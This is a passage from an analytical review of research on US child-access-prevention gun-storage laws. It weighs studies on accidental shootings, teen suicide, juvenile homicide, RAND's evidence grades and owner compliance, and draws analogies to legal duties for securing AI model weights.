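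The last column of the table, which shows injury deaths without a gun, is the most useful check on the rest. These deaths were 15% lower in states with the strictest laws, even though a gun-storage law cannot prevent a drowning or a car crash. Those states were probably becoming safer for children in general, or were safer to begin with. The statistical model draws on differences between states as well as changes within them, so both could affect the result. Dividing the ratio for all gun deaths by the ratio for deaths without a gun (0.72 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.85) gives a rough correction, which reduces the estimated fall in all gun deaths from 28% to 15%. The same correction reduces the fall in accidental gun deaths only from 59% to about 52%. Azad and colleagues regard the effect as specific to guns because other deaths did not fall consistently across the different types of law. That seems reasonable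 for accidental deaths under the strictest laws, but the corrected figure is a better guide to the effect on all gun deaths.

### Stricter laws and shootings by children

*Preventable tragedies* studied shootings by children rather than deaths, using the #NotAnAccident Index, a collection of press reports of children under 18 accidentally shooting themselves or someone else. From 2015 to 2021 the index recorded 2,448 shootings, which killed 926 people and wounded 1,603. Official records for the same years show only 713 children killed in gun accidents, although they should also include children whom adults shot by accident. Death certificates often misclassify accidental gun deaths as homicides, which is one reason to use a second source of data.

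The rate of shootings fell steadily as the laws became stricter:

| Type of law | Rate compared with states that have no storage law |
|---|---|
| Reckless provision | 6% higher (15% lower to 31% higher) |
| Negligent storage, child does gain access | 24% lower (6% to 39%) |
| Negligent storage, child is likely to gain access | 41% lower (22% to 55%) |
| General locking requirement | 72% lower (46% to 85%) |

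If the laws work, they should produce a gradient like this, since a broader duty reaches more households, but states that pass the strictest laws also differ most from states that pass none. All the authors work for Everytown, which campaigns for these laws, and the index is Everytown's own. The method is a bigger concern. Six states strengthened their laws during the seven years, but the model has no separate term for each state, so the study mainly compares different states over the same period and provides little evidence of what happened when a state changed its law. It adjusts for gun ownership, income and several other characteristics, but not for other gun laws. The authors warn that their results cannot establish cause.

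The law probably cannot account for all of the 72%. The paper cites earlier research in which children's risk of accidental gun injury was 85% lower in homes that locked up both guns and ammunition, and a survey in which 54% of owners did not store their guns securely. If 46 of every 100 homes with guns already lock them, and each unlocked home has a risk of 1 and each locked home a risk of 0.15, the total risk is 54 + (46 × 0.15), or about 61. Cutting that by 72% would require about 52 of the 54 unlocked homes to start locking up their guns, while a 24% cut would require about 17.

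Police cannot check in advance whether gun owners follow a storage law, so near-universal compliance would be remarkable. Owners surveyed in states with negligent-storage penalties were no more likely than owners elsewhere to lock their guns, according to The Journalist's Resource. A strict law could also work in other ways, for example by persuading some parents not to keep a gun. Even so, much of the gap between Massachusetts, with 0.6 shootings per million children, and Louisiana, with 15.2, probably has causes other than storage laws.

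The result for reckless-provision laws is easier to accept, because Azad and colleagues, using different data from earlier years, also found no reduction under these laws. A parent who leaves a gun in a drawer and assumes nobody will find it faces little risk of punishment under such a law. A law on weights that punished only knowing disregard of a security risk would probably have the same weakness, because most poor security comes from inattention or cost-cutting.

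### Suicide among teenagers

Teenage suicide is a more demanding test of a storage law than accidental shootings by young children, because a teenager who intends to die will search harder for a gun than a curious six-year-old. It is also slightly closer to the problem of securing weights, where the threat is also someone acting deliberately.

Webster, Vernick and colleagues (2004) made an early comparison across states in *Association between youth-focused firearm laws and youth suicides*, using data on people aged 14 to 20 from 1976 to 2001. They examined storage laws separately from laws that set a minimum age for buying or possessing a handgun. Kivisto and colleagues cite the study as evidence that adolescent suicide fell in states with child access prevention (CAP) laws.

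The later study by Kivisto and colleagues covers 37,652 suicides at ages 14 to 18 between 1991 and 2017, 19,402 of them by gun. It compares each state with itself over time, so only states that passed or repealed a provision during the period affect the estimates. This removes fixed differences between, say, Massachusetts and Louisiana, which makes the design stronger than a comparison of different states at one time. The researchers also found that suicide rates had followed parallel trends before the laws changed.

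Their headline result is an estimated 13.1% fall in gun suicides (2.7% to 22.3%) for each additional provision about safety locks and safe storage. News coverage usually attributes this fall to safe-storage laws as a whole, but a state could have several such provisions. The clearest result within that group was a 34.6% fall in gun suicides (5.4% to 54.7%) for rules that required every gun dealer, not just those with a federal licence, to supply a lock. Provisions that made owners criminally liable did much less well. Only one of those that punished owners for a child's access or use showed a measurable link with gun suicide, and none of those that varied liability with the child's age did.

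The 13.1% fall is therefore mostly evidence about making locks available, and only weak evidence about threatening gun holders with punishment. About 720 teenagers a year died by gun suicide in the study period, so a nationwide fall of that size would mean roughly 94 fewer deaths a year. The researchers caution that the effects come from a minority of states with relatively few guns, and that several of the provisions look difficult to enforce. The closest equivalent for AI would be to require developers to supply working security with any weights they give to a deployer, instead of relying on a penalty if the deployer loses them.

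*The effect of state gun laws on youth suicide by firearm* (Kappelman and Fording, 2021) classified each CAP law as a whole by strength, using data from 41 states from 1981 to 2017. A strong law protects everyone under 18 and carries substantial penalties, while a weak one may stop at a lower age or define negligence narrowly, according to The Journalist's Resource. By the paper's count, six states had strong laws and 22 had weak ones. Gun suicide among people under 24 was 8% lower under strong laws, and weak laws made no clear difference. The 8% may understate the effect on children, because the age group includes adults whom no CAP law covers. Most of the nine excluded states were probably small or had low rates, because federal data are missing where a state has fewer than ten gun suicides in a year.

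### Whether teenagers used other means

If locking up guns only changed how teenagers killed themselves, suicides without a gun should have risen as gun suicides fell. By a rough calculation from the figures in Kivisto and colleagues' study, a 13.1% fall in gun suicides across the whole sample would be about 2,540 deaths. If all of those teenagers had died by another method, other suicides would have risen by about 14%. They fell by 8.7% instead (interval 1.2% to 15.7%). Kappelman and Fording also found no spike in suicides by other means. Cummings and colleagues had found such suicides 5% below expectation among younger children, but the interval ran from 25% lower to 20% higher, so many children could still have switched methods.

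Most teenagers probably do not switch to another method. Kivisto and colleagues note that attempts at this age are often impulsive and that guns are the most lethal method, so a teenager who does switch is more likely to survive. But the 8.7% fall is a problem for the main result, because a gun lock would not obviously prevent a suicide without a gun. Something else was probably improving in these states, and it would have lowered gun suicides too.

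MacAllister and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*, use this to formally correct the published estimates. They take non-gun suicides and gun suicides among adults as negative controls, outcomes that the law should not affect, and adjust the estimates for any effect that appears there. A simple version of the correction, using Kivisto and colleagues' own figures, divides 0.869 by 0.913 and leaves a fall in gun suicides of about 5% instead of 13%. This may correct too much if the laws also discouraged suicide more generally. Gun suicides among adults are also a doubtful control, since a lock that a parent buys to protect a child may also delay the parent's own access to the gun. A general fall in suicide could also have hidden some switching to other methods, because it would have lowered the number of non-gun suicides while switching raised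 it.

One result in the same study does suggest switching between methods. When gun ownership in a state was ten percentage points higher, teenage gun suicides were 39.3% higher but other teenage suicides were 36.6% lower, so the total was only 6.8% higher. Taken at face value, this means that most of the additional gun deaths replaced deaths by other methods. However, no yearly survey of gun ownership exists, so the researchers estimated it partly from the proportion of suicides that involved a gun, which would automatically produce some of this pattern. The link between gun ownership and total suicides also changed from positive in the 1990s to negative after 2009.

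The evidence therefore rules out complete displacement among teenagers more convincingly than partial displacement. It gives little reason to expect that displacement would also be incomplete among people who misuse AI, because a fraudster who cannot get a stolen model has closer substitutes and a more lasting motive than a teenager does.

### RAND's grades and the dispute over its funding

In January 2026, RAND (2026) ended a ten-year programme of gun research with the fifth and last planned edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*. The review covers 18 types of gun policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. For each possible effect of a policy, the reviewers grade the evidence as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. According to Arnold Ventures' *You'll Shoot Your Eye Out*, the highest grade, supportive, requires at least three studies that find effects in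 the same direction, from at least two independent datasets, with no contrary evidence. Rosanna Smart, who co-directs the programme, told the magazine Governing that this grade means a relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise findings.

CAP laws earned that grade for reducing gun suicides and accidental shootings among young people. Since RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), they have also held it for reducing gun homicides in that group. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that no other policy in the fifth edition showed such strong and consistent effects, and that the evidence was strongest for negligent-storage laws. The grade expresses confidence in the existence and direction of an effect, not its size, so a law that prevents 5% of deaths could earn the same grade as one that prevents 30%.

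Critics object to the review's funding. Williams (2026), in *Billionaire-funded 5th Edition of RAND's Gun Policy Report*, published on a gun-rights website, notes that RAND paid for the work itself until 2018 and that Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Laura and John Arnold, has paid since. He calls the Arnolds anti-gun and argues that the conclusions were never in doubt. RAND names Arnold Ventures as the programme's funder and says generally, as it did in *The science of gun policy* (2018), that its publications do not necessarily reflect its sponsors' opinions.

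That is a standard disclaimer and would not persuade a sceptic. The grades are a better defence. RAND found only limited evidence for red-flag laws, which let courts remove guns from people thought dangerous, and inconclusive evidence on how most policies affect mass shootings. A review written to please supporters of gun control would probably have rated the evidence higher in both cases. RAND also publishes its criteria, so anyone can argue that a study it counted should not have qualified.

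The grading method has a weakness regardless of who funds it, because studies can agree by sharing a mistake. The studies by Azad, Kivisto, Kappelman and their colleagues all used federal death records, for overlapping years and many of the same state laws. If those states were becoming safer for unrelated reasons, all three studies would overstate the effect. *The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, 2018) criticised research on gun laws in general for having too little data to detect realistic effects, fitting models with too many terms, and understating uncertainty. A RAND team later used methods meant to avoid such faults. It estimated that CAP laws lower gun deaths at all ages by 6%, with a 97% chance that they lower them at all, according to RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020).

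The fifth edition covers research published up to the end of 2024, so it does not include MacAllister and colleagues' later correction. The correction would be more likely to shrink the estimates for suicide than to reverse them, and it does not affect the evidence on accidents.

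## Comparisons across states: violence against other people

A teenager who shoots someone with a parent's gun resembles a person who misuses a stolen AI model, because both take something dangerous from its lawful holder and deliberately harm a third party with it. Evidence on such shootings is therefore more relevant to the question about weights than evidence on accidents or suicide. But there is less of it, and the main studies' findings on whether storage laws affect violence by adults are hard to reconcile.

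### Homicides by juveniles

*Child access prevention laws and juvenile firearm-related homicides* (Anderson, Sabia and Tekin, 2021) used FBI data from 1985 to 2013 and grouped homicides by the killer's age, not the victim's. Gun homicides by juveniles were 17% lower under child access prevention (CAP) laws. States with the strictest storage standard accounted for most of the effect, which fits the pattern in the studies of child deaths. The effect was stronger among white juveniles, perhaps because white households are more likely to own a gun.

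The three economists then checked two kinds of homicide that a storage law should hardly affect. Homicides that juveniles committed without a gun did not change. Those killings should have fallen if young people in these states had been growing less violent, and risen if juveniles had switched from guns to knives. Gun homicides by adults did not change either, which makes better policing or a general decline in gun crime a less likely explanation. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the laws caused the drop in juvenile gun homicide. Their case is stronger in this respect than the one for teenage suicide, where deaths without a gun also fell.

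However, these two checks don't rule out a cause that affected only juveniles with guns, and the crack cocaine trade is an obvious candidate. It put guns in the hands of many teenagers in the late 1980s, and juvenile gun homicide rose steeply before falling from the mid-1990s. Twelve states passed their storage laws between 1989 and 1993. If the crack trade hit those states harder than others, juvenile gun homicide there would have had further to fall even without the laws. The data also include a killer's age only where the police identified a suspect.

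A fall of 17% is large for a law of this kind. Even if half of juvenile killers used a gun that an owner covered by the law had left unsecured, the law would have had to keep about a third of those guns out of their hands to cause a fall that large. That is hard to believe, because in surveys, owners in negligent-storage states were no more likely than others to lock up their guns. The laws probably prevent some killings by juveniles, but fewer than the estimate implies.

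The adult result is also evidence about theft. Some adults who commit murder use stolen guns, so a law that made guns harder to steal should lower adult gun homicide. Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that CAP laws did so. This is a weak test, because CAP laws mostly concern homes with children, a thief can carry off a small lockbox and open it later, and a stolen gun may end up in another state years after the theft. Suppose a tenth of adult gun homicides involve a gun recently stolen from a home in the same state, and the law prevents a tenth of those thefts. Adult gun homicide would fall by 1%, too little for a comparison between states to detect. The result is evidence against a large benefit from preventing theft but does not rule out a small one.

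### Guns at school

A juvenile has to get hold of a gun before shooting anyone, so researchers can also look for an effect at that earlier stage. Anderson and Sabia (*Child-Access-Prevention Laws, Youths' Gun Carrying, and School Shootings*, 2018) used a national survey of high-school pupils from 1993 to 2013. They estimated that CAP laws reduced gun carrying by 18.5% and the share of pupils threatened or injured with a weapon at school by 19%.

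The drop in gun carrying supports the explanation that Anderson and colleagues give for the fall in homicide. The size of this drop is less certain. A 2016 draft by the same two authors, using the same survey and years, put it at 13%, so the estimate depends noticeably on how they set up the analysis. Pupils may also be less willing to admit to carrying a gun where the law could punish their parents.

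The fall in threats looks too large for a storage law alone to explain, because the figure covers threats with any weapon. If guns accounted for a third of the threats, and threats with a gun fell by the same percentage as gun carrying, total threats would fall by only about 6%. Schools in these states may have been getting safer for other reasons.

Anderson and Sabia found no clear effect on school shootings themselves. *Are gun ownership rates and regulations associated with firearm incidents in American schools?* (Hamlin, 2021) covers a longer period, 1980 to 2019, and 1,275 gun incidents at schools, in which 2,026 people were killed or injured. Hamlin found only weak and inconsistent evidence that incidents declined after states passed CAP laws, set minimum ages for buying guns or made safety training compulsory.

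Such a result was likely even if the laws work. Until 2017 there were generally 20 to 40 incidents a year nationwide. At 30 a year, the average state has one about every 20 months, so if a law prevented a sixth of them, its effect would be almost impossible to distinguish from chance. *State Firearm Laws, Gun Ownership, and K-12 School Shootings* reports that shootings were more common in states with more permissive gun laws, but its measure combines many kinds of gun law, so it cannot isolate the effect of storage rules.

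### How the RAND models work

A team at RAND has estimated the effect of storage laws on gun deaths at all ages, including homicides by adults. Its first main paper, *Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (Schell, Cefalu and colleagues, 2020), covered CAP laws and two kinds of law that loosen restrictions on guns: right-to-carry laws, which make it easier to carry a concealed gun in public, and stand-your-ground laws, which give more legal protection to people who use deadly force in self-defence. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to ten policies and to data up to 2019.

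Difference-in-differences assumes that states with and without a law would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The RAND team assumed instead that a state's death rate changes little from one year to the next and drifts towards the level that the state's characteristics predict. They therefore used a model to forecast each year's rate from earlier years and looked for departures from the forecast in the first five years after a law took effect.

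This creates a technical problem. Suppose a law permanently lowers deaths by 10% from 2000. The rate for 2000 is already low, so a forecast for 2001 based on it will also be low, and the model will wrongly conclude that the law had almost no effect in 2001. Cefalu, Schell and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating effects within nonlinear autoregressive models*, solve this by removing the law's effect from the earlier rate before making the forecast. In simplified form, with one earlier year:

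log(expected rate this year) = a + d × [log(rate last year) − b × L(last year)] + b × L(this year)

L is 1 in years when the law is in force and 0 otherwise. d, between 0 and 1, measures how much of one year's rate carries over into the next, and a is a constant. The law's effect is b, and e^b is the rate ratio, so a rate ratio of 0.94 means 6% fewer deaths than without the law. The full model also uses the rate from two years earlier, national changes in each year, and state characteristics such as income and crime.

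To test the method, Cefalu and colleagues took real death records, picked 15 states at random, gave each an imaginary law with a random starting date, and altered the later deaths by a known amount. They repeated this 1,000 times. When the imaginary law lowered deaths by about 10%, a model without the correction estimated a fall of only about 1%, while the corrected model came within half a percentage point of the true figure on average. The corrected model was accurate in this test, but real states do not adopt laws at random, and the method has no special protection against an unmeasured change that both encourages a state to pass a law and lowers its death rate.

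The RAND estimates are also Bayesian. The researchers begin with a stated range of plausible effects, called a prior, and revise it using the data. Under the 2024 paper's prior, a rise and a fall in deaths are equally likely, and there is a 95% chance that a single policy changes deaths by no more than about 20%, in line with an earlier survey of gun-policy experts. This pulls extreme results towards no effect. The researchers can use the revised range to calculate the probability that a law lowers deaths, which is more useful to a legislator than a test of statistical significance.

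The 2024 estimates for CAP laws, from the fifth year after a law takes effect, are:

| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% interval | Probability that deaths fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gun deaths | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.00 | 98% |
| Gun suicides | 0.98 | 0.93 to 1.03 | 80% |
| Gun homicides | 0.91 | 0.83 to 1.00 | 97% |

CAP laws had clearer results than any other single policy in the study. But Schell and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities hold only if the model is right. Those probabilities cannot include the chance that the researchers left out something important.

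The estimate for all gun deaths has been stable, and the 2020 paper also found a 6% fall. Cefalu and colleagues applied that paper's method and their own simpler one to the same data and got ratios of 0.937 and 0.930. Although these ratios are nearly the same, one interval just included no effect and the other just excluded it, so that difference between intervals can mean little.

In 2020, according to RAND, the laws' effects on homicide and suicide were generally similar in size. By 2024, the estimates were a 9% fall in homicide and only a 2% fall in suicide. Most people would expect the opposite from a law about keeping guns from children, since a lock seems more likely to stop a distressed teenager at home than a murderer.

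Because states tend to adopt gun laws in groups, Schell and colleagues are more confident about the effects of combinations of laws than of single laws. They estimate that gun homicide is 20% lower in a state that has a CAP law and neither of the two looser kinds of law than in a state that has both looser kinds and no CAP law. Some of the 9% attributed to storage laws in the model may be due to the rules on carrying guns.

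### Why a law about children might appear to reduce adult deaths

About 39,000 people a year were dying of gunshot wounds in the United States when the 2020 paper appeared. If every state went from having no CAP law to having one, a 6% fall would mean about 2,300 fewer deaths a year. Children under 15 accounted for about 530 gun deaths a year in the data that Azad and colleagues used, and Kivisto and colleagues counted about 720 gun suicides a year at ages 14 to 18. Preventing all of these deaths would save about 1,250 lives, little more than half of the 2,300, so most of the other people saved would have to be adults.

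Juveniles may have killed some of those adults, because the RAND team counted deaths regardless of the killer's age. But killings by juveniles cannot explain much of the effect on homicide. If juveniles commit a tenth of gun homicides, the 17% fall in those killings that Anderson and colleagues found would lower the total by only 1.7%, compared with the RAND estimate of 9%.

A law could also affect adults directly. A parent who locks up a gun to keep it from a child would have to unlock it before using it in a quarrel, and may calm down first. Some parents may decide not to keep a gun at all. But MacAllister and colleagues point out that owners can generally still reach their own guns, and that only about 10% of US adults live with household guns without personally owning one. Their argument concerns suicide, but it applies equally to an owner who intends to kill someone else.

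Desimone and Markowitz, in *The Effect of Child Access Prevention Laws on Nonfatal Gun Injuries*, found a similar pattern in hospital records from 1988 to 2001. Injuries fell substantially among both children and adults, even after the researchers accounted for a separate trend in each state. This makes it less likely that the adult effect is an artifact of the RAND method. It doesn't establish that the laws caused the decline, because a state where violence was already falling at a changing pace would show the same pattern.

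The figures for suicide suggest that other changes are at least partly responsible. According to MacAllister and colleagues, the 2020 estimates imply that CAP laws in every state would have averted 1,075 gun suicides over six years and also 805 suicides by other means, which a gun lock cannot directly prevent. They add that the estimated effects on gun suicide were nearly the same for adolescents and adults, although the laws are about children.

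In the 2024 paper, the estimated effect on all homicides was somewhat smaller than the effect on gun homicides but generally similar, so killers do not seem to have switched to other weapons in large numbers. Either a storage law that prevented only gun homicides or a general decline in violence would produce this result.

The RAND homicide estimate is hard to combine with the one from Anderson and colleagues. Anderson and colleagues treat the absence of an adult effect as evidence that CAP laws caused the fall among juveniles, but a 9% fall in all gun homicides almost requires an adult effect. An advocate who cites both in support of the same law is therefore relying on findings that are in tension. They can be reconciled if the true fall in all gun homicides is about 2%, which is just inside the RAND interval and would come almost entirely from juveniles. That seems the most reasonable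 reading, and it fits RAND's own evidence review, which gives CAP laws its top grade for reducing homicide among young people but makes no such claim about adults.

### The self-defence objection

Studies that count only children's deaths do not measure harm to other people. Lott and Whitley (2001), in *Safe-Storage Gun Laws*, argue that the laws cause such harm and that it exceeds any benefit. An owner who hears a break-in at night has to find a key or remember a combination before using the gun. If burglars and rapists know that more guns are locked away, they have less reason to fear entering a house. Households without guns would also become less safe, because criminals cannot tell which homes have guns.

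The argument also depends on who obeys the law. Lott and Whitley argue that the people most likely to cause a gun accident are also the most likely to ignore a storage rule. In a newspaper column, Lott (2006) wrote that families that complied had essentially no accidental deaths. Suppose 20 of every 100 households with guns are careless and account for 90% of the accidents. If a law makes half of the 80 careful households lock up their guns and changes nothing in the other 20, it can prevent at most 5% of accidents, while 40 households lose quick access to a weapon.

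Lott and Whitley used nearly twenty years of state and county data and found no fall in accidental gun deaths or suicides among juveniles, but they did find more crime. In their paper's fuller abstract, they estimate that the 15 states with storage laws had an average yearly increase of more than 300 murders, about 3,900 rapes, nearly 25,000 robberies and a larger number of aggravated assaults over the first five full years. They put the cost to victims at more than $2.6 billion a year.

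Later research suggests that CAP laws did not increase murder. The RAND data would usually count an owner who died because a gun was locked away as a homicide victim, so the RAND estimate already subtracts any such deaths from the lives saved. RAND estimates only a 3% probability that CAP laws raised gun homicide. Anderson and colleagues found that adult gun homicide did not change, which is evidence against a large increase as well as a large decrease. But the 300 additional murders Lott and Whitley describe would be an increase of only about 3%, since the 15 states probably had around 10,000 murders a year in total in the early 1990s. An increase of that size could easily come from other differences between states in a period when the crack trade was driving murder rates up and down.

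The robbery figure is the weakest part of their case. Most robberies happen outside the home, so locking up a gun at home would make little difference to the victim. Robbery can therefore serve as a rough check, like non-gun deaths in the studies of children. A large rise in robbery after a storage law suggests that crime in these states was already following a different trend, which would also cast doubt on the figures for murder and rape.

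Cummings and colleagues and later Azad and colleagues did find that accidents fell under some laws, though the early falls were concentrated in a few states. The RAND papers cover only deaths, so they do not address Lott and Whitley's claims about rape and burglary. Later research on deaths has not measured how often a lock prevents an owner from using a gun in time. Lott and Whitley have therefore identified a real gap in the evidence, but their estimate of the harm is not convincing.

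The point about who complies applies to model weights whether or not it is right about crime. Developers that already take security seriously will probably respond first to a new duty, while a neglectful deployer, whose copy is the most likely to leak, may ignore it until an inspector arrives. The self-defence argument also has an equivalent, because strict controls on who can use a model may slow researchers who want it to find and repair software flaws. A count of thefts or attacks would not show this delay.

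### Determined outsiders

None of these studies measured how well locked storage stops a person who has decided to steal a gun. The juveniles in the homicide data may have been determined to hurt someone, but many could get a gun in their own home or a relative's, where nobody would question their presence. The findings therefore apply mainly to people who already have some access, as an AI company's employees and contractors do. Locks often fail to stop even these people. MacAllister and colleagues cite a study in which nearly a quarter of US teenagers in homes where every gun was locked could get to a loaded one in under five minutes.

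Critics of gun-storage laws have long argued that ordinary locks do little against outsiders. *Not-so Safe-Storage Laws*, an article from about 2000 that draws on Lott and Whitley's research, describes ten-year-olds removing trigger locks with screwdrivers or hammers and says that such locks will certainly not stop determined criminals. Supporters of the laws can accept this, but it means that we cannot infer a storage rule's effect on theft from a fall in shootings by children.

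Most CAP laws do not require storage that would resist a burglar, and many excuse the owner if a child broke in, so the absence of a clear effect on adult killings does not show that security against outsiders is futile. A law that required strong safes in every home might have a different effect. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing gun thefts, instead of killings, before and after a state introduced such a requirement. A change in thefts would appear sooner and would not depend on what the thief later did with the gun.

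## Surveys, trials and court records: whether gun owners comply

A storage law can prevent a shooting or a theft only if gun owners respond to it, and many don't know whether their state has one. Surveys show little or no difference in how people store guns under most of these laws. Some trials that gave families suitable equipment produced much larger changes in storage. Most prosecutions come after a shooting. These findings are hard to reconcile with the studies in which deaths fell after states passed storage laws.

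### What owners know about the law

Rowhani-Rahbar, Haviland and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households*, used the 2019 National Firearms Survey, which questioned 4,030 adults in homes with guns, 2,950 of whom owned a gun themselves. The researchers asked whether the respondent's state had a child access prevention (CAP) law and checked the answers against state penal codes. The owners answered as follows:

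| Owner's answer | Owners in states with a CAP law | Owners in states without one |
|---|---|---|
| The state has a CAP law | 36.7% | 18.1% |
| The state has no CAP law | 15.3% | 22.4% |
| Unsure | 48.1% | 59.5% |

In states with a child access prevention (CAP) law, 36.7% of gun owners thought their state had one. That figure probably overstates how many knew about the law, because 18.1% of owners in states without one also thought they had one. If about 18% of owners would say yes whatever their state had done, the laws account for only about 19 percentage points of the 36.7.

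Adults who lived with guns but did not own one knew even less. In states with a CAP law, only 21.5% of them said their state had one, and 70.1% were unsure. Most of these non-owners were women, so in many families the parent who might ask for the gun to be locked up does not know that the law supports her request. Owners knew more about other rules. In states that require background checks for private sales, 60% of owners knew about the requirement, perhaps because people hear about it when they buy or sell a gun. Owners have no similar occasion to learn about a storage law.

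Deborah Azrael, a Harvard researcher who worked on the survey, told Connecticut Public (2020) that believing you live in a CAP state affects how you store your guns more than actually living in one does. If the belief causes the behaviour, states could improve gun storage by publicising their existing laws. But locking up their guns may also lead people to assume that the law requires it.

Even on the favourable reading, the effect would be small. If believing in the law made owners 20 percentage points more likely to lock up their guns, and the law gave that belief to an extra 19% of owners, locking would rise by about four points. Ignorance of the law is not a serious obstacle for a large AI developer, whose lawyers follow new legislation, but a small deployer storing a copy of someone else's model might well not realise that it has a duty to secure that copy.

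### Storage with and without a law

*Child Access Prevention Laws and Firearm Storage* used the same 2019 survey and found that, after adjusting for other differences, gun owners under negligent-storage laws were no less likely than other owners to keep at least one gun unlocked. It concludes that these laws have at best modest effects on storage and that earlier research overstated how many lives they save.

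The measure it used is blunt. Someone who locks up five guns and leaves an unloaded hunting rifle in a wardrobe counts the same as someone with a loaded pistol beside the bed. If a law persuaded the second person to lock up the pistol but not an old shotgun, the measure would not change.

Two later studies counted only guns that were both loaded and unlocked, and found some differences. For *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US*, Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,264 owners in 2023, nearly a third of whom kept at least one gun loaded and unlocked. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found no clear difference between owners who lived under a CAP law of any kind and those who did not, but owners under the strictest laws were less likely to keep a gun loaded and unlocked. In a separate analysis by county, CAP laws were associated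 with safer storage only in the least socially vulnerable counties, which are broadly the better-off ones.

*Child access prevention laws and firearm storage practices among households with children* (Lu and Berg, 2026) used a much larger sample: 26,466 gun owners with children at home in 24 states. In states with child access prevention laws, 7.0% of these households kept a gun loaded and unlocked, the most dangerous kind of storage, compared with 11.8% in the other states. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms. After adjustment, the link between these laws and safer storage was stronger in states whose other gun laws were weak.

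The strictest storage laws are mostly in states with strict gun laws generally, so Oliphant and colleagues' result would lead one to expect the opposite pattern. Both findings could be right if strong wording helps and a state's first gun law also makes more difference than its tenth. But with only 24 states, a few unusual ones could produce such a pattern by chance. The data also come from a telephone survey, and according to *Firearm safe storage practices among firearm owners in rural and urban households*, its questions do not show whether unloaded guns are locked.

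Another national survey points back towards the sceptical result. Kruis, Choi and Kinney (2026), in *Locked and Unloaded*, found that state storage laws had little influence on whether owners locked up their guns, while owners with safety training were more likely to do so. (Careful people may be more likely to seek training, so the training need not be the cause.)

Pallin, Wintemute and Kravitz-Wirtz surveyed 2,558 California adults for *Firearm Practices, Perceptions of Safety, and Opinions on Injury Prevention Strategies* (2021). They found that most homes with both guns and children did not keep every gun locked and unloaded, even though California already had the strictest type of child access prevention (CAP) law. Some of these homes may have been within the law, which did not require both precautions for every gun, but the result gives little reason to think that nearly everyone obeys.

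### What Washington State's improvement can show

All of these surveys compare states at a single time, so they cannot show whether anyone changed their habits. *Household Firearm Storage Practices* (Conrick, Banks and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by combining six rounds of a Washington State telephone survey, with 27,721 respondents from homes with guns. The share who said that every gun was locked and unloaded rose from 34.9% in 2013 to 48.8% in 2022. A 2019 state law allows prosecutors to charge an owner if someone who may not legally have a gun obtains an unsecured one and causes harm with it.

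The researchers say they did not design the study to evaluate this law. It has no comparison state, so we can't tell how much storage would have improved without the law. *Household firearm access, storage, perceptions, and discussions among U.S. military veterans* provides weak evidence that storage was also improving elsewhere. Nationally, the proportion of veterans with an unlocked gun fell from 66% in 2015 to 53.7% in 2022, although the two surveys defined the group differently. If storage in states like Washington also improved by 12 points, the law, the education campaigns and everything else particular to Washington would together explain only about two points of its 14-point improvement.

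Gun storage may instead have worsened nationally, in which case Washington's policies deserve more credit. CeaseFirePA's *New research reveals nearly 7 million children live in homes with unsecured firearms* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a recent study, reports that 6.7 million children live with a loaded, unlocked gun and that the problem has grown over ten years. That number can rise because more families buy guns, even if owners are no more careless, so the increase does not establish that storage habits have worsened.

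The timing doesn't help much either, because Conrick and colleagues fitted one steady trend to the whole decade, which cannot show whether storage improved faster after 2019. Storage improved at almost the same pace in homes with children as in homes without them. There was no clear improvement in small towns and rural areas.

### Why owners leave guns unlocked

Anestis, Moceri-Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Firearm Storage Practices in the US, 2022*, asked 2,152 gun owners how they stored their guns and why. More than half did not use a locking device on every gun. Of those owners, 49.3% said they did not need one and 44.8% said it would take too long to reach the gun in an emergency. So few cited the price that the researchers did not report a percentage. When asked what might change their minds, owners with unlocked guns most often named keeping the gun from a child (48.5%),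 followed by preventing theft (36.9%).

The questionnaire did not list the law as a reason for locking a gun. Only 4.7% of owners who already used a lock chose "other", which suggests that few think of the law as their reason. But people don't always know why they do things, and a law might have influenced the advice they received.

The belief that no lock is needed weakens many CAP laws, and heavier sentences would not fix this. An owner who is sure that no child will find the gun is equally sure that the penalty for letting a child find it will never apply. A rule against leaving any gun unlocked avoids this problem, but only if someone might check. An AI company that doubts anyone would target it may similarly discount a penalty for letting its model weights be stolen, which is a reason to require specific precautions and inspect for them.

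*Factors Associated With Prioritizing Quick Firearm Access Over Suicide Prevention*, a 2025 survey of 2,873 adults with guns at home, found that 36.5% thought it made more sense to keep a gun unlocked for an emergency, even if this increased the risk of a suicide in the home. A small fine is unlikely to persuade people who have already accepted that risk to lock up their guns, but a safe that opens in two seconds might.

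### Trials of cabinets, locks and counselling

The largest effect comes from a randomised trial with 255 gun-owning households in six Alaska Native villages in western Alaska, described in Medical Xpress' *Installing gun cabinets in homes improves safe firearm storage* (2012). The researchers installed a free metal cabinet, worth $80, in half of the homes at the start and in the others a year later, and gave each family a short safety message. Before the trial, 93% of the homes had at least one unlocked gun. After a year, 35% of the homes with cabinets did, compared with 89% of those still waiting for one. The researchers looked for unlocked guns themselves as well as asking residents. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2012) quoted Dr Grossman, who worked on the trial, as calling the effects quite durable.

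That gap of 54 percentage points implies an equipment cost of $150 to $300 for each additional home that stopped leaving guns unlocked, depending on whether homes received one cabinet or two. A gap this large is unlikely in most other places, because hardly anyone in these villages locked up every gun beforehand and the researchers installed the cabinets.

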